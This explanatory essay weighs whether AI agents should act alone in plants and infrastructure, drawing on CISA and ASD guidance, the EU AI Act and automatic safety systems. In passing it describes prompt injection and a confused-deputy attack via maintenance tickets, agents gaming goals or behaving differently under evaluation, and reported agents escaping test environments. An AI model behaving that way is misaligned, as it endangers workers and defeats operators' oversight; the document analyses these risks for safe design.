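# Should AI agents be allowed to act on their own where physical safety is at stake?

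## What it means for an AI agent to act alone in a safety-critical system

Power stations, water works, chemical plants and railways depend on computers that run physical machinery. An AI agent is software that uses a machine-learning model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, instead of only giving advice. Such agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies from other countries. People who run, regulate and study these systems disagree about whether an agent should ever act there without asking anyone first.

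In a hypothetical chemical works, a reaction gives off heat, and a pump pushes cooling water through a jacket around the vessel. At 2:10 a.m., an agent that monitors the plant's network detects commands going to the pump's controller from an engineering laptop. The commands slow the pump and raise the temperature at which an alarm sounds. Nobody has sent such commands at that hour before. An intruder may have taken over the laptop, or a contractor may be doing a planned job that somebody forgot to log. The agent can alert the control room operator, block the laptop's connection, or stop the pump.

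The equipment in this scene is operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) for programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The pump is part of a control loop, in which a sensor measures the water temperature, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point), and the motor changes speed on the controller's command. The controller here is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs stored instructions repeatedly. A supervisory system gathers readings from many controllers, displays them to the operator and sends the operator's commands back to the controllers. Engineers call this system SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is spread over a wide area, as in a water network,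 and a distributed control system when it is all on one site.

A safety instrumented system has the narrow job of bringing a process to a safe state, one the plant can hold without endangering anyone, when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. It typically consists of sensors, a logic unit, and valves or switches. NIST explains that engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from ordinary process control so that a failure there could not disable it. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which puts an intruder or an AI agent on the control network a step closer to the equipment that should catch their mistakes.

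### Safety functions, process adjustments and security responses

Arguments about AI in plants often conflate three things an agent might do: perform a safety function, adjust the process, and respond to a suspected cyberattack. These tasks require different evidence and go wrong in different ways.

The vocabulary for safety functions comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, the main standard for equipment that performs them. In an overview of that standard, IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, a note from a maker of industrial controls, gives an example that applies to the pump. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Heat-resistant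 insulation on the windings protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to respond to an input.

A safety function in this sense is precisely specified. In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture. The specification gives the hazard, the measurement, the limit, the action and the time allowed. It also requires the function to reduce the risk of rupture by a factor of 150, so a vessel that would otherwise rupture once in ten years should rupture about once in 1,500 years. The function makes ruptures less frequent but does not make them less severe.

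The pump's controller adjusts the process all day. An agent with this job might raise the flow on a hot afternoon or slow the pump to save electricity. Some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, according to December 2025 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners. A poor adjustment wastes energy or spoils a batch. A very bad one pushes the process towards the limits that the safety instrumented system enforces, and safety then depends on how well the engineers set those limits.

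To respond to a suspected attack, an agent has to infer who is acting and why. It can measure a pressure of 2.6 bar without knowing who caused it, but a command to slow the pump looks the same whether an intruder or a contractor sent it. The agent has to tell them apart from evidence such as the hour, the source of the connection and the content of the commands.

People class this kind of action as security, which ordinarily means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That label fits well enough in an office, where somebody loses an hour's work if a security tool wrongly blocks a laptop. In a plant, the same act can physically harm people in two ways.

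Both the attack and the defence against it can cause physical harm. Among the incidents that OT operators may face, NIST lists unauthorized changes to commands or alarm thresholds that could endanger human life, false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action, and interference with safety systems. The commands in the pump case are unauthorized changes of this kind. NIST also lists blocked or delayed information that leaves operators unable to see or control the process, which a defender can cause by blocking traffic. If the agent cuts a connection that also carries the operator's traffic to the pump, it produces one of the effects an attacker might have wanted. Stopping the pump is more drastic, because it removes the cooling.

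NIST's rule for such conflicts is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." This is a sound warning to IT staff who bring office habits into a plant, but it does not settle the pump case, because leaving an intruder in control of the cooling water also impairs safety.

### A ladder of autonomy

Engineers ranked levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. A version of the scale appears in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the human factors design standard published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The table applies the four levels most relevant here to blocking the laptop.

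| Step | What the agent does | What happens if the operator does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reports the commands and recommends a block | The laptop stays connected |
| Act after approval | Prepares the block and applies it once the operator agrees | The laptop stays connected |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces a block in sixty seconds and applies it unless the operator refuses | The laptop loses its connection |
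| Act and report | Applies the block at once, then informs the operator | The laptop has already lost its connection |

When an operator doesn't respond, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a system subject to veto goes ahead. This difference may well be small in a well-staffed control room, but it is large when the only operator on a night shift is busy with another alarm. An autonomous response is an action that a system takes based on its own detection, without prior human approval of that action, so autonomous responses begin at the veto step of this ladder.

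Oversight is usually called human in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens, and human on the loop when the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, call this the crucial distinction among their modes of oversight. For some actions, though, a person who finds out afterwards can't provide real oversight, because reversing the action doesn't undo its effects. If an agent blocks a contractor's laptop, an operator can lift the block in seconds, though perhaps not before the contractor's job has failed. If an agent stops a pump that cools a vessel, an operator can restart the pump but can't restore the minutes of cooling that were lost.

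Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its designers make it consult a person before each step, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which for an AI agent depends largely on the tools it can use. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does so all night without supervision, has much autonomy and little agency. So an agent that may block a single laptop without asking could well be a smaller risk than one that can reach every controller on the site and asks each time.

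An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It could save a copy of the suspicious traffic and report afterwards, block the laptop unless the operator objects, and only advise on stopping the pump. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise expect infrastructure to use several modes of oversight at once, depending on the function. The FAA took a similar approach with its own scale. It allowed high levels of automation for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk, but advised that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action where both are greater. Under that advice, the agent would recommend whether to stop the pump and leave the decision to the operator.

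### How an agent differs from fixed automation

Industrial plants have long let machines act alone. A valve that opens at 2.6 bar does so without human approval, a point that supporters of autonomous response emphasise. But an engineer can describe the valve's entire behaviour in one sentence. Much of the logic in a programmable logic controller (PLC) takes longer to describe but is just as fixed, so the same readings will produce the same output in ten years as they do today. An agent built on a large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to a prompt, differs from these devices in several ways.

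An AI agent chooses among open-ended actions. ASD's ACSC says such agents are distinctive because they pursue underspecified objectives. The owner supplies a goal such as "minimise downtime for this server", the conditions that trigger the agent, some tools and permission to use them, and the model works out the steps. Suppose the owner of the pump agent asks it to protect the pump from unauthorized commands. It might block the laptop, disable the account behind it, load an earlier program into the controller, or do all of these in an order that nobody at the plant has considered. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences and so turn a minor error into a major operational problem. They also describe how an agent can meet its goal as worded but defeat the purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require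 a reboot.

The agent may also respond differently to the same input, because the engineers who build LLMs usually include some randomness, as CISA notes. It might block a set of commands one night and only raise an alert about the same commands the next. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the agent's behaviour still can't be described in one sentence, as the valve's can, because a small difference in the logs, messages and tickets it reads may change what it does. Unlike a pressure switch, the agent is also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will process and the agent follows them.

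No one can therefore list the agent's behaviour in advance. A tester can raise the pressure to 2.6 bar and time the valve, but has no comparable list of situations and correct responses for the agent. The Australian-led guidance acknowledges that this unpredictability makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment.

Some machine learning systems have a narrower range of actions than an LLM agent. Engineers can train a model to recognise odd network traffic and connect it to a single fixed action. Such a system can misjudge the traffic, but it cannot invent a new response. An LLM agent with a broad set of tools can do both. When a vendor calls a product autonomous, it is worth asking which of the two kinds it is.

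### The question, and three answers to it

Whether an agent should be allowed to act alone depends on which actions it would take, on what evidence, and with what consequences if it is wrong.

If the agent blocks the laptop's connection to the pump controller only because of the odd hour, and the laptop belongs to a contractor, the contractor is cut off partway through a job and the controller may be left with half its new settings. The case for a block is stronger if the work schedule shows no job that night and the flow of cooling water is already falling. It is hard to think of evidence that would justify stopping the pump while the reaction gives off heat, because the running pump is part of what keeps people safe. But if the same pump were filling a tank that was about to overflow with solvent, stopping it may be the safe choice, so whether the agent should send that command depends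 on the process the pump serves.

Inaction has consequences too. If the intruder is real and the agent only sends an alert, the vessel can heat up while the operator looks elsewhere, and the alarm is now set too high to help. The safety instrumented system is then the remaining protection against an accident, unless the intruder has reached it too.

NIST's design advice supports both sides of the disagreement. NIST says that human oversight and control of a dangerous process are essential in most safety-critical operations, but also that people may be unable to meet some timing requirements reliably, so automated controllers may be necessary. Both sides can accept these two statements. But a suspected attack can be uncertain enough to need human judgment and also require a response faster than a person can give.

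One answer is that the agent may detect, explain and recommend, but a person must approve every action that could affect the process. Another is that the agent decides, because a fault or an intruder can do damage before a person approves a response. The third is bounded autonomy, under which the agent takes only listed actions alone, within limits that something outside the agent enforces, and refers everything else to a person.

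## The case for leaving the decision to people

People who want a person to approve every action on the process still expect the agent to investigate and advise. In the chemical works at 2:10 a.m., they would have it pick out the odd commands to the pump, check them against the work schedule and recommend a response. The operator would then decide whether to block the laptop.

National cybersecurity agencies have set out versions of this position in some detail. They argue mainly that AI is still too unreliable to act alone near dangerous equipment, though they don't claim that human operators are fast or seldom wrong. They add that people remain responsible for safety whatever tools they use. Better AI would weaken the argument about reliability but would have little effect on the one about responsibility.

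### The 2025 guidance for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the advice aimed most directly at plants. CISA, a US agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. BP, which runs plants, and several security vendors, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, also contributed.

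CISA and its partner agencies write that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in an industrial setting, and that it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false answers or data. They list unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production among the possible results.

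Supporters of human control also warn of cascading failures, because AI can link actions more tightly, leaving less time to catch an error. For example, an agent in a chemical plant might misread a vessel's temperature, slow the cooling pump and raise the flow of raw material within the same second. An operator making those changes by hand would have had some time after the first one to notice the temperature moving the wrong way.

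The sentence's scope depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" only for functional safety, so stopping the pump or overriding a protective limit clearly counts. Blocking the laptop looks like a security response, but it becomes a safety decision if the same connection carries readings or commands that the plant needs. The sentence also names only LLMs, and the agencies describe the small pre-trained models inside some controllers without objecting to them.

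More generally, the agencies also advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing latency as well as safety. Latency is the delay before a system responds, and AI may be too slow for the strict timing that some industrial processes need. An LLM that takes several seconds to compose an answer is quicker than most operators but far slower than a pressure switch, so it may be a poor choice for emergencies that leave no time to consult a person.

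The agencies distinguish passive systems, which only make recommendations, from active systems, which influence the process directly. The plant can feed a passive system's recommendations into its change management process, in which engineers review and record changes before making them. The agencies advise caution with active systems, since a problem can escalate before the operators know about it.

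#### Keeping the agent outside

The agencies would also restrict what an agent can physically reach. They prefer that the plant push selected data out to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back in. Some plants enforce such a rule with a data diode, which carries traffic in only one direction.

With one-way flow, the question of approval hardly arises, because an agent on the far side of the diode can't block the laptop or control the pump. It can tell the operator that the commands to the pump look hostile. An intruder who takes over the agent gets no route into the plant, but he can use the agent to mislead the operator. If he makes it recommend an emergency stop of the cooling pump and she trusts the recommendation, he can get the pump stopped without sending it a command.

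CISA and its partners give an example of a system built along these lines. A machine learning model with read-only access to plant data recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. A separate statistical check flags any recommendation far outside the usual range, and the operators see both on their ordinary screens. The system also keeps a timestamped log of its inputs and outputs, so that people can later reconstruct why it made a recommendation.

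#### Falling back to people and conventional controls

The agencies assume that AI will sometimes fail, and they want every process that uses it to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should set thresholds in advance for switching back, such as a minimum accuracy for the AI system. Engineers should also add the new ways of failing and the steps for bypassing the AI to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.

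Manual control works as a fallback only if someone still knows how to run the system. An operator who has only watched an agent run a cooling system for three years may not be much help when the agent fails. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it breaks down, so the agencies recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and what they can see and hear. They also list practice as a benefit of keeping people in the loop, because an operator who regularly makes such decisions is better prepared for an emergency.

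#### What the guidance leaves open

The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary. It also stops well short of banning autonomous control. Its advice to limit AI control that has no human in the loop accepts that some will exist. One use the agencies list for AI in local controllers is "maintaining a known safe state", which a controller would have to do without waiting for permission.

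Elsewhere the agencies consider AI that actively updates control logic, the stored instructions that a controller follows. They do not rule this out, but they ask for points at which a person steps in, for instance when a reading crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor disagrees. They also mention autonomous defence of OT and IT systems as an example of what runs on a company's business networks. The agencies therefore presume against letting an agent act alone, more strongly the closer the AI is to the physical process and most strongly for language models, but they do not oppose everything an agent might do alone.

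The agencies offer little data to support their position. The guidance gives no failure rates for AI in plants and no count of accidents that AI has caused. Its authority comes from the agreement of nine agencies and their plausible reasons. Those are good grounds for taking it seriously while the technology is new and has a short record, but that assessment could change once plants have more experience to report.

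### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Five months later, in early May 2026, six agencies led by ASD's ACSC issued their guidance on AI agents. They wrote it for ordinary IT environments and refer plant owners to the December document for governance in OT. Their main rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Suitable work is repetitive and well defined. The agencies also suggest asking first whether the task needs doing at all, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it.

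In the pump case, this rule would probably let the agent save a copy of the suspicious traffic and draft an incident report. It would probably not let the agent cut a connection to the cooling pump's controller, because that is hard to describe as low-risk. The agencies do not discuss this case, but it would be strange to apply a looser rule to a chemical plant than to an office.

The agencies also argue that LLM-based agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that current evaluations cover only some of the conditions in which an agent will work. They consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably while these gaps remain. A plant owner who has watched an agent handle a hundred simulated intrusions well therefore has limited evidence that it will handle a real one well.

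Giving an agent control of equipment can also give intruders a way to control it. Someone with few permissions can get a trusted agent with many permissions to do what he could not do himself, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. An intruder who cannot command the pump might still be able to file a maintenance ticket. If the agent reads tickets and has authority over the controller, a well-worded request could get it to operate the pump for him. The action would look legitimate in the log because a trusted agent took it, so the intrusion would be harder to detect.

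ASD's ACSC and its partners want a human to approve high-impact actions beforehand, as well as any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no part in that choice. Otherwise the rule would be easy to defeat, because an agent that could classify its own actions might label the block on the laptop as minor and go ahead. Designers should also prevent an agent approved for harmless work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

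The agencies present these limits as provisional. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They recommend phased deployment, giving an agent more autonomy as people come to understand it and withdrawing autonomy after failures. The case for these limits would weaken if agents built up a long, well-documented safety record.

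Their advice was no less cautious the following summer. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber centre's parent agency, encouraged organisations to explore AI, but told those adopting agents to start with lower-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice and recommended that a person review and approve what their agents do, after an incident it linked to the risk of agents finding loopholes in their goals.

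### Nuclear and aviation regulators

Nuclear and aviation regulators have dealt for decades with machines that act in dangerous settings, and they tend to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The FAA advises that when uncertainty and risk are high, automation should only suggest an action. This is close to the cybersecurity agencies' position, although the FAA's advice dates from 2003, long before language models.

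The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes several levels of AI use, from machines that help a person decide, to machines that decide under human supervision, to machines that decide with no human intervention. The commission expects that systems may need closer scrutiny the less they rely on people. This position is weaker than requiring that a person always decide. It puts the burden of proof on the company that wants the autonomy, and leaves open whether anyone could meet it for a reactor.

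### Someone must be able to answer for the act

The case so far has rested mostly on the shortcomings of AI, which may shrink. The argument from responsibility does not depend on those shortcomings.

Suppose the agent wrongly blocks a contractor's laptop. The block leaves the controller with half its new settings, and the vessel overheats and injures a worker. Inspectors and the worker's family will want someone to explain why the plant cut the connection, accept blame if the reason was poor, and make any necessary changes. The agent can generate an explanation, but it has no licence or job to lose, and nobody can sue it or sensibly forgive it.

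We can reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. When an action can injure people, some person must be able to answer for it.
2. A person can answer for an action only if she chose it, or could at least have foreseen and prevented it.
3. When an agent works out its own response from its own reading of the evidence, nobody chose that response, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen it.
4. So before such an action happens, a person must choose it.

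One objection is that people can be held responsible for a device that acts without their approval. Nobody approves each opening of a relief valve, but if it opens at the wrong pressure, the engineer who specified the pressure setting or the company that neglected the valve's maintenance is responsible. On this view, the people who install an AI agent should likewise be responsible for what it does.

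A defender of the argument can reply that the engineer and the owner knew different things. The valve's behaviour is fixed, so the engineer who specified it chose each of its actions in advance. The owner of an agent with a broad goal and many tools can answer for choosing to install it, but he did not choose to cut off this contractor on this night and may have had no idea that the agent would. A court can still make him pay, as it can make an employer pay for an employee's mistake, but the employee is a person who weighed the decision and can be questioned about it.

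This defence seems right that responsibility becomes harder to assign as an agent's actions become harder to foresee, but it doesn't show that someone must approve each action separately. If an engineer allows an agent to take one specific action on its own, such as blocking one named laptop from one controller for ten minutes, she can foresee that action about as well as the opening of a valve, though she may not be able to foresee when the agent will take it. The argument from responsibility is therefore much stronger against an open-ended agent than against a narrow one.

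#### Tracing a decision afterwards

It may be difficult even to establish what happened. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe several agents working together on a task such as approving payments, where one plans, another retrieves information and a third executes, each within a limited scope. When the result is wrong, the logs are fragmented, the reasoning is opaque and no single component clearly made the mistake.

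A decision in a plant could be split up in the same way. One agent labels the commands to a pump as hostile, a second uses that label to choose a response, and a third blocks the commands. No agent has both seen the traffic and chosen the block. An approval step would at least give one person the chance to review the whole decision.

The agencies recommend measures that would help even without human approval. CISA and its partners want logs to show the AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can separate its actions from those of people and ordinary machines. They also want owners to settle everyone's roles in advance, to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that an organisation's policies should define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. These steps would help investigators identify who is responsible,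 but that person may have had no real influence over what the agent did.

In the December guidance, CISA and its partners also write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." In context, this is a more modest claim than that people should make the safety decisions. The guidance explains that people make the tools that put oversight and failsafe practices into effect, and that AI tools are no different. On this view people are responsible for the relief valve too, although none of them approves its opening. Nobody can therefore use "the AI did it" as an excuse, but an owner can't tell from this statement which decisions to keep for the operator.

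### What EU law asks for

The European Union has written part of this thinking into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, meaning the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, and disregard or reverse its output. The design should help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and it must halt in a safe state. For the pump agent, this means the cooling must keep running when the agent is switched off.

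Article 26 puts a matching duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires human oversight, but it does not require a person to approve each action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. An agent that blocks a laptop and immediately informs the operator could probably comply, as long as the operator can understand the block and lift it. An agent that stops a cooling pump and then reports it would be much harder to defend, because the operator can't recover the lost minutes of cooling.

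#### Which systems are covered

An AI system can fall into the EU AI Act's high-risk class because its use is on a list. The list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical works, so an agent at one would be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a product that is covered by EU product law and requires an outside assessment.

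In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* tightened the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider determines that purpose. A system that only improves performance or convenience does not perform a safety function, even if it is part of a regulated product.

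Relabeling a product to remove its safety purpose would not be enough to take it outside the definition, which has a second branch. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts chlorine doses at a water works to save money has no stated safety purpose, but it would still count because it could poison people if it malfunctioned.

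It is unclear whether Article 14 applies to agents that respond to cyberattacks. A recital in the original Act, which is explanatory and not itself a rule, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. A provider could therefore argue that Article 14 doesn't apply to its intrusion-response agent, even though blocking the wrong connection can leave operators unable to see or control the process. A regulator could answer that the second branch applies because a malfunction of the agent endangers people.

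#### When the duties begin

The amendment also postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses, including those in water and electricity supply. For safety components of regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess and supervise the systems. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any operator of a waterworks or power grid.

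Some systems may be exempt for much longer. The duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A private water company that installs an agent in the summer of 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change, because suppliers replace these models often.

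The Act's requirements reach machinery and civil aviation through each sector's own rules. The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules under aviation law, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and certification procedures. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore get their human oversight requirements for AI systems from aviation rules, and the details may differ from those for a waterworks.

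### Blame without control

Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee a second judgement. At 2:10 a.m. the operator sees a message asking her to approve blocking the laptop. She is not a network specialist and can't tell an intruder's command from a contractor's. The only explanation on her screen comes from the agent, and part of it may be made up. She accepts because the agent is usually right. If it is wrong this time, the plant can blame her because the log shows her name beside the decision.

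This reply is a problem for the argument from responsibility because it relies on one of that argument's own premises, that people can answer only for what they chose or could have foreseen and prevented. If so, an operator who had no way to judge the agent's recommendation can't fully answer for accepting it. Her approval may even make things worse by drawing attention away from the people who designed the agent, chose the alarm settings and put only one person on the night shift.

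The agencies themselves provide some of the evidence for the reply. ASD's ACSC and its partners concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the agents' logs are often too long and repetitive to be of much use. CISA and its partners do not settle whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. They also note that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. An operator who has dealt with forty false alarms in one night will probably give the next recommendation less thought.

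Defenders of human approval can answer that this is a reason to improve it. The operator needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a flow meter, a work schedule or a contractor she can call. She needs training in how the agent fails. She also needs the authority to refuse without having to justify herself to a manager afterwards, which is presumably part of what Article 26 means by authority. If designers reserve approval for the few actions with serious consequences, she may have enough attention for them. A plant could test whether its operators catch bad recommendations by slipping some into drills and counting how many they refuse.

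Sometimes there is no time for a person to deliberate. If a vessel will overheat in ninety seconds, the operator can't call the contractor, read the logs and think. The most consistent response for someone who holds this position is to admit this and argue that such an emergency is a job for the safety instrumented system, whose limits engineers chose and tested in advance, rather than for the operator or the agent. Simple equipment would then handle whatever can't wait, while people would make the decisions that need judgement, with advice from the agent.

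That division of labour works well as long as the safety system is intact and covers the hazard. It provides much less protection when an intruder has already reached the safety system, or when damage builds up without crossing any limit the system measures. In those cases, requiring the agent to wait for approval protects the plant from the agent's mistakes, but it also gives the intruder time to act while the operator decides.

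## The case for letting agents respond on their own

Supporters of autonomous response argue that an intruder gains time while an agent waits for approval. They say that some attacks and faults do their damage before a person can react, and that many sites have nobody on duty who could judge the right response. Waiting is also a choice, they argue, and people sometimes die because of it. They add that engineers have long let machines act without permission where lives are at stake, so letting an agent do the same can't be wrong in principle.

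The first three steps explain why someone might want an agent to act alone in the chemical works at 2:10 a.m., but they don't show that it would act well. Acting quickly doesn't help if the agent blocks the wrong connection. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, which has to show that people can reasonably trust a machine with such a decision.

### Too slow, or not there

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that AI can now discover and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from an incident. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. His comparison is a little uneven, because the months include repairs and the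 15 minutes cover only the break-in. He recommends faster patching, firewalls, divided networks and backups of known-safe settings, but doesn't ask for autonomous response.

The shortage of specialists is easier to accept. Darktrace's white paper *Managing AI Decision-Making in Cyber Security* argues that keeping a security team on duty around the clock is often unfeasible. Darktrace sells autonomous response, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is surely true of a small water company. The night operator at the chemical works knows pumps but not network traffic, and a specialist on call would have to wake up, log in and read the evidence before advising him.

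Anthony Lui, who builds AI systems for infrastructure operators at the consultancy Cognizant, reports that clients who wanted an AI assistant a year ago now ask whether a system can act at 3 a.m. without waking anyone. He thinks it can, provided the agent starts by only recommending actions for a person to approve, and then takes pre-approved, low-risk actions that staff can reverse. Lui also warns that an attacker who rewrites an agent's instructions can use it to act inside the plant, possibly without leaving a trace.

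### Waiting has victims

Supporters of autonomous response say that rules requiring human approval look safer than they are, because people rarely count the harm that comes from doing nothing. If an agent wrongly stops a pump and a worker is hurt, investigators will find the command in the log and ask who allowed it. If the worker suffers the same injury because nobody answered the agent's alert, they will probably blame the intruder.

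Darktrace's *The double extortion business* describes an attack on a transport company by a criminal group using the Conti ransomware. The group copied more than three terabytes of data over four days, then began encrypting the company's files close to midnight. Staff found the ransom note the next day. The company was trialling Darktrace's product and had allowed it to detect threats but not to act. Darktrace says autonomous response would have ended the attack at the first suspicious connections, but Darktrace sells the product and nobody can check the claim. The timeline also weakens the case for acting without approval, because four days is plenty of time for a person to approve a block. A company that read its alerts each morning might have stopped the theft too.

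Military aviation offers better evidence. By the early 1990s, US Air Force engineers had a working system that could fly a fighter away from the ground by itself, but the programme stopped because of a flawed reading of accident data. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro recounts that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003 and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. When he added them, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to miss the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

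The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in September 2014. Before then, people died in crashes that it might have prevented. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* names two of them, the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer, who flew into terrain in 2001. A later commander of George's squadron said the system could have saved them. Air Force Magazine describes another F-16 pilot who died in late 2014, just as the installation began and in the same month that the system first saved a life.

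Such cases are easy to overstate. After Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quoted two former F-16 pilots. One thought that installing the ground-collision avoidance system earlier might have prevented several of the country's crashes. The other warned against blaming this crash on the missing system, which can't work if the mission computer it relies on has failed. Taiwan's installation was delayed because engineers needed years to adapt a digital system to older jets with analogue flight controls, not because of distrust of machines.

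### Machines that already act alone

#### Protection relays

When lightning short-circuits a power line, the current can rise high enough to destroy equipment. A protection relay measures the line's voltage and current, and when it detects a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. The simplest relays trip when the current stays above a set level for a set time, as IEEE's *Power System Protection* explains.

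When a fault occurred on a 109-mile power line in New Mexico in September 2019, the protection at one end identified it in 1.56 milliseconds, according to T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech*, an account based on the relay maker's data. The current stopped after about 24 milliseconds, most of which the breaker took to physically open, and nobody could have approved the decision in that time.

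NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Its *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) distinguishes two qualities that a relay needs. Dependability means that it operates when it should, and security here means that it doesn't operate when it shouldn't. Engineers also want selectivity, which means taking as little equipment out of service as possible. The same terms fit the pump agent, which should catch the intruder, leave the contractor alone, and cut off one laptop instead of the whole control network.

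Relays sometimes misoperate. SEL, the company that made the relays in New Mexico, attributes 60% of the misoperations since 2011 to communications errors, hardware malfunctions, and mistakes in logic and settings. Grid operators investigate these errors but keep the relays, because equipment would burn out if every response needed human approval first.

#### Safety instrumented systems

The safety instrumented system at the chemical works acts more slowly, but still without human approval. Its sensors, logic unit and valves are on standby most of the time, as ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains.

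Engineers designing an automatic shutdown compare the time it takes with the time between a reading crossing the trip point and the process reaching the condition they want to prevent. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) calls this interval the available response time. Suppose a vessel would reach its design limit 30 seconds after the temperature crosses the trip point. If the sensor lags by 8 seconds, the logic takes 1 second and the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the shutdown finishes in 19 seconds. If wear slows the valve to 25 seconds, the shutdown takes 34 seconds and comes too late, although every part of it worked. Engineers can calculate this in advance because they know the hazard, the limit and the action.

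#### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The system that Mapes championed, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), comes closest to what supporters of AI agents have in mind, because it takes control away from a person. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls into a climb at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back once the jet is clear of the ground. The pilot can also override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

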